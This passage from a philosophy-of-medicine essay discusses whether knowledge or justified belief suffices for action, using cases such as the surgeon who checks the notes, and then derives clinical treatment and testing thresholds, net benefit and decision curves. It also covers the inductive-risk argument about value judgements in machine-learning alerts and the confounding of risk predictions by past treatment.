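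Other cases are harder for the necessity claim. Brown imagines a woman who looks up her train online, not knowing that a hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's. Both timetables happen to list a train at 12.20. Her belief that there is a 12.20 train is justified and true, but most philosophers would say it isn't knowledge, because it is true only by luck. They call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier. Something similar could happen in the neonatal unit if the laboratory swapped the labels on two babies' blood cultures and both were positive. The doctor would treat each baby for an infection the baby really had, but based on the other baby's test result.

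Hawthorne and Stanley's general reply is that a person who has every reason to think she knows something, but doesn't, breaks the norm by acting on it, though she has a good excuse. Brown finds this unconvincing, and the case of the swapped labels suggests why, since the laboratory plainly needs an excuse but it is hard to say what the doctor needs one for. Littlejohn, in *Must We Act Only on What We Know?*, makes the same point with a woman who repays ten dollars in genuine notes, unaware that she is in a place full of counterfeits. She doesn't know that she has repaid the debt, but Littlejohn can't see what would be wrong with her acting on the belief that she has.

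Gao (2016), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, reports that Littlejohn later accepted a knowledge norm. Gao argues, however, that people can reasonably act on propositions they don't believe. In Gao's example, Mary has to work out quickly how much fuel a spacecraft needs to reach the moon and return. She uses Newton's laws, which she believes are false but close enough for the purpose. A defender of the norm will say that Mary's real premise is that the laws are close enough, which she knows. Gao replies that Mary could reason from that longer premise but doesn't have to, and that nobody would criticise her for simply multiplying mass by acceleration.

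In another of Gao's cases, a woman loses an argument with a sceptic, sincerely suspends judgement on whether there is a cup of coffee in her hand, and drinks the coffee. Gao admits that the woman can be understood as still believing in the cup, and insists only that some possible person in her position would really lack the belief. The moon case is better because it doesn't depend on any such claim about psychology. It counts against both the knowledge norm and Durán and Jongsma's claim that belief is necessary, unless the belief they require is only that the laws are accurate enough.

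Gao uses the same example to argue against the sufficiency claim. If Mary has only twenty seconds, she would be unreasonable to calculate with general relativity, even if she knew it was the true theory. But that is because the calculation would take too long. Nobody doubts that her knowledge is secure, so the case is a poor guide to whether well-founded beliefs are ever too weak to act on.

### The surgeon who checks the notes

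Brown has a more direct counterexample to the sufficiency claim. A surgeon examines a patient in the morning, finds that the left kidney is diseased, and decides to remove it that afternoon. She reads the notes once the patient is under anaesthetic. A puzzled student asks a nurse whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. The nurse replies that of course she does, but she shouldn't operate before checking because of what would happen if she removed the wrong one.

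The example relies on the idea that two people can know the same thing, one on better grounds than the other. One person may know from the newspaper that a film starts at seven, while another has read the newspaper and also called the cinema. If grounds for knowledge vary in strength, Brown sees no reason why the weakest should be good enough for every purpose.

Arithmetic supports the nurse. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the harm done by checking. Suppose that surgeons this sure of themselves are wrong once in 10,000 operations, and that the notes would always reveal the mistake. Then the surgeon should check if removing the wrong kidney is more than 10,000 times as bad as a minute's delay, which it surely is. Yet most of us would say that a surgeon who is right 9,999 times in 10,000 knows which kidney to remove.

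Hawthorne and Stanley can't accept both that the surgeon knows it is the left kidney and that the surgeon should still check the notes. In the version of decision theory they favour, whatever a person knows has a probability of 1. If the surgeon knows it is the left kidney, the chance of a mistake is already zero, and reading the notes is a waste of time.

They see a similar difficulty with bets. In Brown's version, Liz knows that she was born in England, but she would be foolish to accept a bet in which she wins £1 if she was and loses her home if she wasn't. One of their replies is that Liz stops knowing where she was born when so much depends on it. The other is that she would be right to take the bet, but that taking it looks wrong because only a person with a dangerous character would do it, since someone who bets her home when she knows will also bet it when she merely seems to know.

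Brown answers that if Liz often seems to know things when she doesn't, it is doubtful that she knows where she was born. If she rarely makes that mistake, her willingness to bet may not be a fault. Similarly, people cross the road when it looks clear, even though someone is occasionally killed doing so.

The comparison with roads doesn't quite work for the surgeon. Few people could live without crossing roads, but reading the notes takes so little effort that a surgeon who never reads them seems to have a fault. This doesn't help Hawthorne and Stanley much, though. If the habit of checking is a good one because each check is worth the small effort it takes, it is hard to see why this surgeon should skip this check.

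Whether a justified belief is enough to act on depends a good deal on how easy it is to find out more. Peet and Pitcovski, in *Lost in Transmission*, imagine a patient who has one of two conditions, one treated by amputating an arm and the other by amputating a leg. A respected doctor tells him he has the first. Another doctor is waiting in the next room with a second opinion, which he could easily hear, and it would be irrational to have the surgery without hearing it. If there were no second doctor, Peet and Pitcovski think, he could surely act on the first one's word. What he may do changes although his evidence about his condition stays the same. So the doctor with the silent monitor should at least examine the baby before she moves him, however good her grounds for thinking he is well.

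### The oncologist and the student

Lackey (2010), in *Acting on Knowledge*, also rejects the sufficiency claim, arguing that in various cases a person clearly knows something but isn't in a good enough epistemic position to act on it. Her best-known medical example comes from a separate 2011 paper on what people may *assert*. Bird and Hills (2024) quote the example in full in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*.

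Matilda, an experienced oncologist, orders scans for Derek, who has severe abdominal pain. The results arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda tells Derek this, and it is correct. In Lackey's view, Matilda knows that Derek has pancreatic cancer, but her knowledge is *second-hand*, because it comes only from Nancy's word, and *isolated*, because she knows almost nothing else that bears on it. Lackey thinks an expert shouldn't flatly assert a diagnosis on that basis, because she ought to be able to at least partly explain or justify the diagnosis.

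The example doesn't directly show what Matilda may do. Suppose she books Derek in for surgery instead of telling him the diagnosis. That would be rash, but one obvious reason is that she doesn't know how large the tumour is or whether it has spread, and the choice of treatment depends on both. She would lack this information even if her grounds for diagnosing pancreatic cancer were perfectly good. The surgeon example is a cleaner test for action because the surgeon has only to decide which kidney to remove.

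Even as a case about assertion, the example has drawn several objections. Anderson (2020), in *Knowledge and Assertion*, denies that Matilda knows the diagnosis, partly because she couldn't tell Derek whether the cancer is terminal or how big the tumour is. But a person can know that a house is on fire without knowing which room the fire started in.

*Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge* argues that people's reactions to the case depend on details that Lackey leaves open, such as whether Derek wants Matilda's own opinion or would accept any oncologist's. To avoid doubts about a student's competence, Benton makes Nancy a fellow oncologist, and then has her sit in on the appointment. Matilda gives the same diagnosis on the same grounds, but this now seems acceptable because Nancy can answer Derek's questions. If so, the original fault can't have been in Matilda's grounds.

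Benton thinks it is too strict even to require that an expert assert something only if she knows it and has good reason to think that somebody can explain it to the hearer. Matilda, a doctor, could tell her patient Derek that the diagnosis isn't in doubt but that she hasn't had time to review all the tests, and offer him another appointment soon. Derek might be disappointed, but any resentment would be about how a doctor should treat a patient, not about whether she knew enough to give the diagnosis.

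Bird and Hills don't share Lackey's reaction. They suspect this is because they live with a national health service, where patients rely on the system as a whole and care less about which member of staff did the work. Their main argument is that medicine and science couldn't function if experts never passed on isolated, second-hand knowledge. When a family doctor orders blood tests to look for a lingering infection and learns from the laboratory that the patient is anaemic, the doctor tells him so. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, briefed the public throughout the pandemic on figures and vaccine results that were mostly other people's work.

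They also argue that Lackey's view has an awkward consequence. On that view, Matilda could properly tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer and that whatever Nancy knows is true, but she could not properly tell him that he has cancer.

Bird and Hills's argument is persuasive about assertion, but it doesn't successfully defend the claim that knowledge is sufficient for action, and they don't offer it for that purpose. They disagree with each other about whether knowledge is always sufficient even for assertion. The surgeon's knowledge is also first-hand rather than second-hand, so a defence of second-hand knowledge can't explain why she should check.

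### Replacing the student with an algorithm

Suppose that a program reads Derek's scans and displays only "pancreatic cancer". Matilda's belief is as isolated as before, but it is less clearly knowledge. The man who believes his lottery ticket will lose has a 99.99% chance of being right, and Hawthorne and Stanley still deny that he knows it. The doctor with the silent monitor has just under a 99% chance of being right. If the lottery is a fair comparison, no success rate short of 100% would give either doctor knowledge.

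Whether it is fair depends on why the program makes mistakes. On a common view, a person knows something only if her belief couldn't easily have been false, and a losing ticket could easily have won. If the program goes wrong only on blurred scans, Matilda might know its diagnosis is right whenever the scan is sharp. But if its errors are scattered among scans that look just like Derek's, her position is much more like the ticket holder's. According to the knowledge norm, she may then act on the odds that the diagnosis is right, but not on the diagnosis itself. That is sensible advice even for people who reject the norm, because it discourages doctors from treating "99% likely" as "certain".

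Nor can a program sit in on the appointment and explain itself as Nancy could. This matters less than it seems to. In a further version of the case, Benton replaces Nancy at the appointment with Rachel, another oncologist who has read the same results but isn't the source of Matilda's belief. Matilda's statement still seems fine. So Derek needs somebody who can explain the diagnosis, and it needn't be whoever made it. If a radiologist can look at the scan and point to the tumour, it hardly matters that the program is a black box. The infection alert is harder, because it may respond to patterns in the heart rate that no doctor can recognise, in which case nobody could play Rachel's part. (What patients are entitled to have explained to them is a further question.)

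Bird and Hills come close to discussing algorithms in their example of Sarah, a haematologist. Laboratory staff, and "increasingly" an automated system, analyse the easy blood tests and send her only the result. When the data are hard to interpret, they send her the data as well. Sarah may properly tell a patient that he is anaemic from the result alone, because receiving only the result means that the case was easy. Nancy, too, would presumably have said something if the scans had puzzled her. A program that displays the same two words for easy and baffling scans gives Matilda no such assurance, so she would have more reason to look at the scans herself than she had with Nancy.

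### When high stakes raise the standard for belief

A defender of the sufficiency claim can deny that the surgeon knows, rather than accept that she knows but should check. On this view, she knew in the morning that the left kidney was diseased, when she was not about to operate. In the operating theatre a mistake would be disastrous, so the standard for knowing is higher and she no longer meets it. This reply relies on *pragmatic encroachment*, the view that whether a person knows or justifiably believes something depends partly on practical matters such as the stakes. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argue for it from the principle that a person knows something only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true. Stanley defends a version in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005).

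The usual example is a man who passes his bank on a Friday, sees a long queue, and considers coming back the next day. He was there on a Saturday two weeks ago and found it open. If it hardly matters when he pays in his cheques, he can reasonably come back on Saturday. If he will be in serious trouble unless they are in by Monday, he should go in and ask about the opening hours. Brown sets out the argument that defenders of encroachment build on this:

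1. A person may rely on a proposition in deciding what to do if and only if he knows it.
2. The man may rely on the bank's being open on Saturday when the stakes are low, but not when they are high.
3. So he knows that it will be open when the stakes are low, but not when they are high.
4. The two situations differ only in the stakes.
5. So whether he knows depends partly on the stakes.

Brown accepts the second step but rejects the first because of cases like the surgeon's. Defenders of encroachment can't answer that the stakes deprive the surgeon of her knowledge, since the argument is supposed to establish that stakes can do this. But they can offer the knowledge norm and encroachment together as the best overall explanation of the cases, and Brown leaves that possibility open.

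For the doctor, encroachment would bring the two kinds of trust closer together. Suppose she uses the silent monitor first to decide which babies to examine last on her round, and then to decide whether to move this baby to the smaller hospital. If the stakes affect justification, she may be justified in believing that he isn't infected when she plans her round but not when she plans the move. She then shouldn't trust the monitor either doxastically or pragmatically when deciding on the move. On Durán and Jongsma's account, the monitor is equally reliable both times, so her belief is equally justified and only the action differs. They could adopt encroachment by letting the stakes set the minimum reliability, which their definition leaves open. But a nurse and a doctor facing different stakes might then differ in what they were justified in believing, even when looking at the same screen.

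The two kinds of trust would still separate over the painless gallstones, and over antibiotics given as a precaution.

People who think the stakes make no difference to knowledge have to explain why the man at the bank would hesitate to say "I know it's open on Saturday" when a lot depends on it. Brown argues that the claim would be true but misleading, because in that conversation it would suggest that he could rule out a recent change of hours.

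Defenders of encroachment have more to explain, because the nurse says that *of course* the surgeon knows, and this doesn't sound like a mistake. In another of Brown's cases, a lecturer doesn't look at the list before telling a student that she has passed. The lecturer's colleague objects to the risk but doesn't deny that the lecturer knew.

It is also odd for knowledge to vary while the evidence stays the same. A medical student with nothing at stake might know that the baby isn't infected, while the doctor, looking at the same screen, does not. If the student tells her, does she now know? Critics call gaining knowledge in this way *knowledge laundering*. Piñeros Glasscock replies in *Acquittal from Knowledge Laundering* that the objection relies on faulty principles about how knowledge passes between people, and that these principles would cause trouble for any theory.

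Supporters of the link between knowledge and action also disagree about which explains the other. Hawthorne and Stanley think waiting until Saturday would be irrational for the man at the bank because he doesn't know. They read Fantl and McGrath as holding the reverse, that he doesn't know because waiting would be irrational. Weinshtock Saadon, in *Knowledge and Action*, argues that the necessity claim and the sufficiency claim support opposite answers, so knowledge might be necessary for rational action or sufficient for it, but not both.

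A change to the surgeon's case makes the difference between the views clearer. Suppose the notes have been lost and the patient is bleeding, so the surgeon has to operate at once. Her evidence about which kidney to remove is no better than before, and removing the wrong one would be just as bad. If knowing a proposition requires only that it be rational to act as if it were true, she may come to know which kidney to remove because the notes are missing. That is hard to believe. It is more natural to say that she knew all along and no longer has a reason to wait.

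Bets with small stakes and terrible odds cause a different problem. Liz would be silly to bet £3 on where she was born to win a tiny fraction of a penny, even though £3 is not a high stake. Hawthorne and Stanley concede that the appeal to stakes does not help with such bets, and that someone who relied on it alone would have to recommend them.

Brown's view seems better on balance, mainly because it fits what we would naturally say about the surgeon both before and after the notes disappear. The doctor doesn't have to settle the dispute, though, as long as she remembers that raising the standard for knowledge doesn't change the odds. Whether or not she counts as knowing that the baby is well, the chance that he is infected is still a little over 1%, and she has to weigh that against what he would gain from the move.

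## Setting the probability at which to act

Suppose the doctor accepts that a baby with an alert has a 20% chance of being infected. Whether that justifies antibiotics depends on how much they would help the baby if he is infected and how much they would harm him if he isn't. In the 1970s, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out how to combine this benefit and harm into a single cut-off probability, the *treatment threshold*.

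### Deriving the treatment threshold

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. The baby is either infected or not, and the doctor either treats him or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The benefit of treatment, *B*, is how much better off an infected baby is with antibiotics than without them. The harm, *H*, is how much worse off an uninfected baby is with them than without. If *p* is the probability of infection, treating does more good than harm on average when:

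p × B > (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives:

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, so the doctor doesn't have to measure either in any particular unit.

Suppose the benefit of antibiotics to an infected baby is 19 times the harm to an uninfected one. With H = 1 and B = 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and a 20% risk is well above it. If the doctor treated all 200 babies with alerts, the 40 infected ones would gain a total of 760 units and the 160 uninfected ones would lose 160. So she should treat each of these babies, even though each is probably not infected.

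Suppose that another patient has a 90% chance of having a slow-growing tumour. The only treatment is a major operation, which would leave her slightly better off if she has the tumour and much worse off if she doesn't. With H = 19 and B = 1, the threshold is 95%. The diagnosis is probably right, but she shouldn't have the operation, because its expected benefit is 0.9 units and its expected harm is 1.9.

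The benefit in these sums is the value of the cure minus the harm of side effects, which sick patients suffer too. Curing either disease might be worth 20 units. The antibiotics do 1 unit of harm to every patient and the operation does 19, so the net benefit is 19 for the infected baby and 1 for the woman with the tumour. When side effects are the same for the sick and the well, the threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the value of the cure.

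Sometimes acting early has no benefit. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, cites a trial in which doctors detected a rise in CA-125, a blood marker of ovarian cancer, and started chemotherapy earlier, but patients lived no longer. If the benefit, B, is zero, the threshold is 100%, and even a perfect prediction wouldn't justify starting early.

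### Stricter or looser than belief

Durán and Jongsma's thesis that justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for action makes action sound harder to justify than belief. The two invented cases suggest that neither belief nor action always has the stricter standard. If belief requires a probability of at least 90%, the doctor shouldn't believe that the baby is infected but should treat him, and she may believe that the woman has a tumour but shouldn't operate. Lowering the standard for belief to just over 50% doesn't change either verdict. A defender of pragmatic encroachment could deny that the belief about the tumour is justified when so much depends on it, but the baby's case would still be a counterexample to the thesis, because on that view high stakes make belief harder to justify.

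The thesis is right only in that the doctor needs good grounds for thinking the baby's risk is above the threshold. That belief is easy to justify when the threshold is 5% and her best estimate is 20%, since she could have overestimated the risk by a factor of three and still be right to treat.

The formula also assumes that the doctor should aim for the best outcome on average. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, discusses a more cautious rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. For the doctor, the worst outcome is an untreated infection, so under this rule she would have to treat every baby in the unit, with or without an alert, even if only one in a million were infected. Jeffrey thinks this much caution is a poor general policy but sometimes appropriate, though he admits that he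 has no account of when.

### When to test first

Often the doctor can also order another test. For these cases, Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two more thresholds. Below the *testing threshold*, she should neither test nor treat. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, she should treat without testing. In between, she should test and base treatment on the result. The MSD Manual's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* calls the test-treatment threshold the "treatment threshold".

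The range is based on the idea that a test is useful only if its result could change what the doctor does. In an example from the US National Academies, an exercise test would put the probability of disease at 98% if abnormal and 76% if normal. A doctor whose treatment threshold was 50% would treat the patient either way, so she wouldn't need the test.

Suppose a rapid blood test for infection has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and that taking the blood does a baby a fifth as much harm as unnecessary antibiotics. Writing T for that harm, and keeping H = 1 and B = 19, the two cut-offs are:

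Testing threshold = ((1 − specificity) × H + T) / ((1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B) = 0.3 / 17.2, or about 1.7%

Test-treatment threshold = (specificity × H − T) / (specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B) = 0.7 / 2.8, or 25%

So the doctor should test a baby with an alert, whose risk of infection is 20%, before giving antibiotics. She should neither test nor treat a baby without an alert, whose risk is a little over 1%. This assumes the test result comes back immediately. If an infected baby would lose more than about 4% of the benefit of treatment by waiting for the result, she should treat the baby with the alert right away.

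A fourth option is to start antibiotics while waiting for a blood culture, as staff do at the St. Louis hospital, and stop them if the culture is negative. A few days of antibiotics presumably do less harm than a full course. If they did half as much harm, the threshold for starting them would fall from 5% to about 2.6%.

The standard formulas also use one fixed sensitivity and specificity for each test. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many tests give a number rather than a yes or no, and the best cut-off depends on how probable the disease was before the test. A doctor who thinks infection is unlikely can treat only if the reading is very high, and one who thinks it is likely can treat unless the reading is very low. Adjusting the cut-off this way makes a test worth doing over a wider range of probabilities, so doctors who follow the standard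 formulas will test too little.

### Two groups of physicians with one prediction

In Durán and Jongsma's example, one group of physicians gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms. Both groups can put the baby's risk at 20% and still act differently because their treatment thresholds differ. Durán and Jongsma describe the groups as interpreting the data in different ways, but nothing in the example requires them to read the prediction differently.

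If the second group literally thought antibiotics were proportionate only once infection was certain, their threshold would be close to 100%. Even a threshold of 95% would mean unnecessary antibiotics are 19 times as bad as leaving an infected baby untreated, which is hard to believe when the disease can kill. Two other readings of their position are more charitable.

One reading is that they think waiting does little damage. They would still treat an infected baby, but later, so the relevant benefit is from treating now rather than at the first symptom. If the infection would do most of its damage before anyone noticed a symptom, that benefit is still about 19 units and the threshold is still about 5%. If waiting would do an infected baby only 3 units of harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, and a 20% risk is below it. On this reading, the two groups disagree about how fast sepsis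 progresses in babies under observation, which research could settle.

Alternatively, they may agree with the first group about all the facts but mind the side effects more. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this by multiplying the harm of treatment in the formula by the weight the decision-maker gives it. Someone who gives the harm of antibiotics five times the usual weight has a threshold of 5/20, again 25%. More research wouldn't settle this disagreement, since it is about how much weight the side effects should have.

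Durán and Jongsma say there may be several "correct" ways of acting on the same data. For any given H and B, the formula allows only one correct action, unless the probability is exactly at the threshold. So they are right only if there is more than one reasonable way to estimate or weigh the harms. That seems true of the side effects of antibiotics in infancy, some of which appear years later.

The first group's calculation changes slightly when they give antibiotics to prevent an infection that hasn't begun. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against using Pauker and Kassirer's formula when the disease is the event that doctors hope to prevent, because the formula then counts the risk of that event twice, once as the probability of disease and once as part of how bad the outcome is. They instead divide the harm of treatment, as a fraction of the harm of the event, by the share of events that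 treatment prevents. If a course of antibiotics did 4% as much harm as an infection and prevented 80% of infections, these physicians should give it to babies whose risk without treatment was above 5%.

### Net benefit

A hospital considering buying the infection-alert program wants to know whether acting on its alerts would do more good than harm across all its babies, which accuracy figures don't show. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) ask whether doctors should switch to a new test with 10% higher specificity but 5% lower sensitivity than the old one. If those are percentage points, switching would spare 95 uninfected babies among the 1,000 unnecessary treatment and miss an average of 2.5 more infections. The switch would be worthwhile unless missing an infection is more than 38 times as bad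 as treating a baby unnecessarily.

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, looked for a measure that would take such consequences into account but would need no data beyond those used to test the program. Their measure, *net benefit*, counts the correct positive results and subtracts the false ones, after scaling the false ones down to reflect how much less they matter:

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

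Here n is the number of patients and t is the treatment threshold. The scaling factor, t / (1 − t), equals H / B. Vickers and colleagues explain it with the example of a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were 20% or more. By choosing 20%, he shows that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

At a 5% threshold, each false alert counts for 1/19 of a correct one, so the net benefit of treating every baby with an alert is 0.04 − 0.16/19, or about 0.032. This is as good as treating about 32 infected babies in every 1,000 and no uninfected ones. At 25%, each false alert counts for a third of a correct one, and the net benefit is 0.04 − 0.16/3, or about −0.013. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero at every threshold.

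| Treatment threshold | Missed infection compared with unnecessary treatment | Treat babies with alerts | Treat every baby | Treat no baby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times as bad | 0.038 | **0.040** | 0 |
| 5% | 19 times as bad | **0.032** | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 times as bad | **0.022** | −0.056 | 0 |
| 25% | 3 times as bad | −0.013 | −0.267 | **0** |

The program's sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value are the same in every row. A hospital should use the program if its doctors have a threshold of 5%. At 25% it would do better to ignore the program, and at 1% it should give all its babies antibiotics.

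In *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, Hoessly (2026) shows that acting on a program's positive results beats treating no one exactly when its positive predictive value is above the threshold. It beats treating everyone exactly when the rate of disease among the patients it doesn't flag is below the threshold. For the infection alert those figures are 20% and 1.25%, so acting on its alerts is the best of the three policies for any threshold between them. A *decision curve* shows this by plotting net benefit against threshold. Vickers and colleagues drew one for 740 men whose doctors had recommended a biopsy, about a quarter of whom had cancer. Using a statistical model to choose which men to biopsy was better than biopsying all of them at thresholds above about 10%, and better than biopsying none of them at thresholds below about 90%. The researchers thought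 most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, so they could recommend the model without knowing any individual man's threshold.

For the infection alert, however, some reasonable thresholds fall outside the useful range, and the limits of that range are uncertain. The 95% interval for the positive predictive value has an upper limit of 26%, so the data don't quite establish that acting on the alerts does more harm than good at a threshold of 25%.

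The useful range moves when circumstances change. If the infection rate fell to 2%, only about 9% of alerts would be correct. A doctor with a threshold of 10% would then do better to treat none of the babies, but if she hadn't noticed the change, she would keep treating those with alerts. Her threshold would still be reasonable, but she would be wrong about how likely an alert is to be correct.

Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if nobody has tied the threshold to the real harms and benefits of a particular treatment in a particular setting. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which compares programs that screen for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5% to 50%. At 5%, a missed case counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, and at 50% the two count as equally bad. A program that does well across the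 whole range is a safe choice, but if two programs are each better over part of it, someone still has to decide how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary intervention.

### The cut-off inside a yes-or-no alert

So far the doctor has chosen the threshold. But the alert sounds only when some score inside the program passes a cut-off, and somebody chose that cut-off before she arrived. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital programme, PREDICT, whose staff show the clinical team a table of possible cut-offs with the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at each. The team can then weigh missed cases against wasted effort. One way to choose is to set a limit on the number of alerts for each correct one, such as two or three. (The infection alert needs five.)

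Another way is to choose the cut-off with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When the treatment threshold equals the disease rate, and in general only then, net benefit equals the disease rate multiplied by Youden's index. So a developer who maximises the index in a unit where 5% of babies are infected has in effect decided that a missed infection is 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. If the infection rate fell to 2%, the same method would imply a ratio of 49, even though the harms of infection and antibiotics hadn't changed.

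Philosophers were arguing about such choices long before medical AI existed. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasons that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner concludes that scientists have to make value judgements to do science. Philosophers now call this the argument from *inductive risk*, a term that Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, traces to Carl Hempel.

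Jeffrey agrees that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, but concludes that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory has tested a sample of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a single verdict of safe or unsafe may not suit both. Applying the stricter standard to both would still be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey thinks the laboratory should give the physician and the vet the probability that the vaccine is free of live virus and let each of them decide.

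The same thing can happen with the infection alert, which is right about 20 of the 50 very early babies it flags but only 20 of the other 150. A doctor with a threshold of 25% gets nothing useful from a yes-or-no alert that doesn't separate the two groups. If the screen showed "40%" for the very early babies and "13%" for the rest, she could treat only the very early ones, for a net benefit of 0.02 − 0.03/3, or 0.01. A doctor with a threshold of 5% would still treat all 200.

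In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) applies Rudner's argument to programs that sort cases into two classes, such as patients with and without a disease. Karaca argues that developers need social values to build such programs as well as to evaluate them, since both tasks involve deciding how much each kind of error matters. The argument is most convincing for a program that gives only a yes or no. If a program produces a probability first, someone other than the developers can often change the cut-off without rebuilding the program.

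### Whether a probability is free of values

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He argues that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 20%, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replies that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He doesn't explain what they are doing when they report a probability, and he admits that Rudner's objection is among the most serious difficulties for his view. Another difficulty is that textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probability.

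Rudner's reply has some force in the neonatal unit. Whether 200 alerts are enough data to justify putting "20%" on a screen depends on how doctors will use the figure. An interval of 15% to 26% is precise enough for a doctor whose threshold is 5%, but not for one whose threshold is 20%. Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, similarly argues that inductive risk raises the standard for validating an opaque program. But reporting a probability involves a much smaller value judgement than issuing a yes-or-no alert. A developer can report the interval and let the doctor check whether it includes her threshold.

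In *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg (2025) defends a similar middle position about how developers design learning algorithms. Sterkenburg thinks that some arguments that the algorithms must contain values are too quick, because developers also have purely epistemic reasons for their choices, but that putting those reasons into practice inevitably brings in other values.

Patients' own values are another reason to prefer a probability. Of two men with a 15% risk of prostate cancer, one might want a biopsy at any risk above 10% and the other only above 20%. A program that displayed "biopsy recommended" for every risk above a fixed cut-off would give both men the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) consider a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no known disorder. His doctor may think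 that two years of daily growth hormone injections aren't worth the risk of rare side effects, while the boy may think they are worth it for even a chance of two more centimetres. Yu and colleagues instructed the language model GPT-4 to respond to the case as the boy's doctor, insurer and parents, to show how users can steer such a model towards different values. They suggest that medical AI should draw on decision analysis, which estimates the probabilities of outcomes separately from the value people place on them.

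Véliz and colleagues worry that patients and doctors can't identify the values built into a black box's recommendations. If it recommends a course of chemotherapy, they can't tell whether that choice depends on the patient being willing to put up with a lot of pain to live longer. Véliz and colleagues think this may undermine her autonomy and informed consent. In response to similar worries, Durán and Jongsma argue that the problem comes from offering the patient only one option rather than from opacity. They would have the program list several suitable treatments, with the risks and side effects of each.

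Durán and Jongsma seem to be right about the infection alert. Doctors could read every line of a program that sounded an alert above a score of 0.6 and still not know what ratio of harms the 0.6 stood for. A black box that displayed a well-tested probability would let them weigh those harms themselves. The chemotherapy program is a harder case because it has already combined many probabilities with assumptions about what the patient wants. A list of treatments would help her less if the program had ranked them by how long she would live and nobody had told her.

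Véliz and colleagues also point out that a program may seem only to diagnose but contain a view about what counts as a healthy or normal body. Replacing a yes or no with a probability doesn't remove that view. A program trained on the St. Louis records, which count some culture-negative babies as sepsis cases, would partly predict which babies doctors keep treating. A doctor who had worked out her threshold for bacterial infection couldn't simply compare it with that program's output.

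## Checking that the output answers the question the decision asks

Suppose the hospital buys a second program, which estimates a baby's chance of dying within the next week. Its estimates are well tested, and for one baby it displays 1%. Nearly every similar baby in the developers' records got antibiotics early, so 1% is the risk for babies who get them. The risk without them could be much higher, so the estimate doesn't give the doctor a reason to hold off on antibiotics.

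### Two risks that look alike

The program estimates the risk under the care that patients usually get:

P(Y = 1 | X = x)

Here Y = 1 means that the patient dies, X stands for the facts the program has about a patient, x is what those facts are for this one, and the vertical bar means "given that". The doctor needs the risk under each of her options:

P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) and P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x)

Y₁ is the outcome the patient would have with treatment, and Y₀ is the outcome without it. The difference between the two risks is the effect of treatment on patients like this one. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient. If doctors treated almost all such patients in the past, the program's figure will be close to the risk with treatment, and doctors can learn almost nothing from it about the risk without treatment.

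Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) distinguish risk "under current care" from "prediction under intervention" in *The risks of risk assessment*. They think that models meant to guide treatment should estimate the second and that most don't.

### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate programs were neural networks. A less accurate program produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than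 other patients.

A made-up example shows how badly this could have gone. Suppose 5% of the asthma patients die with intensive care and 15% would die without it, while 10% of other patients die on an ordinary ward and 12% would die at home.

| | Die under usual care | Would die at home | Lives saved by usual care, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asthma** | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| **No asthma** | 10% | 12% | 2 |

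A program that put the asthma patients' risk at 5% would be exactly right about the data. If the hospital sent 1,000 of them home because of that figure, 150 would die instead of 50. The program also ranks the two groups in the wrong order for deciding who needs a bed, because the group with the lower risk gains five times as much from hospital care.

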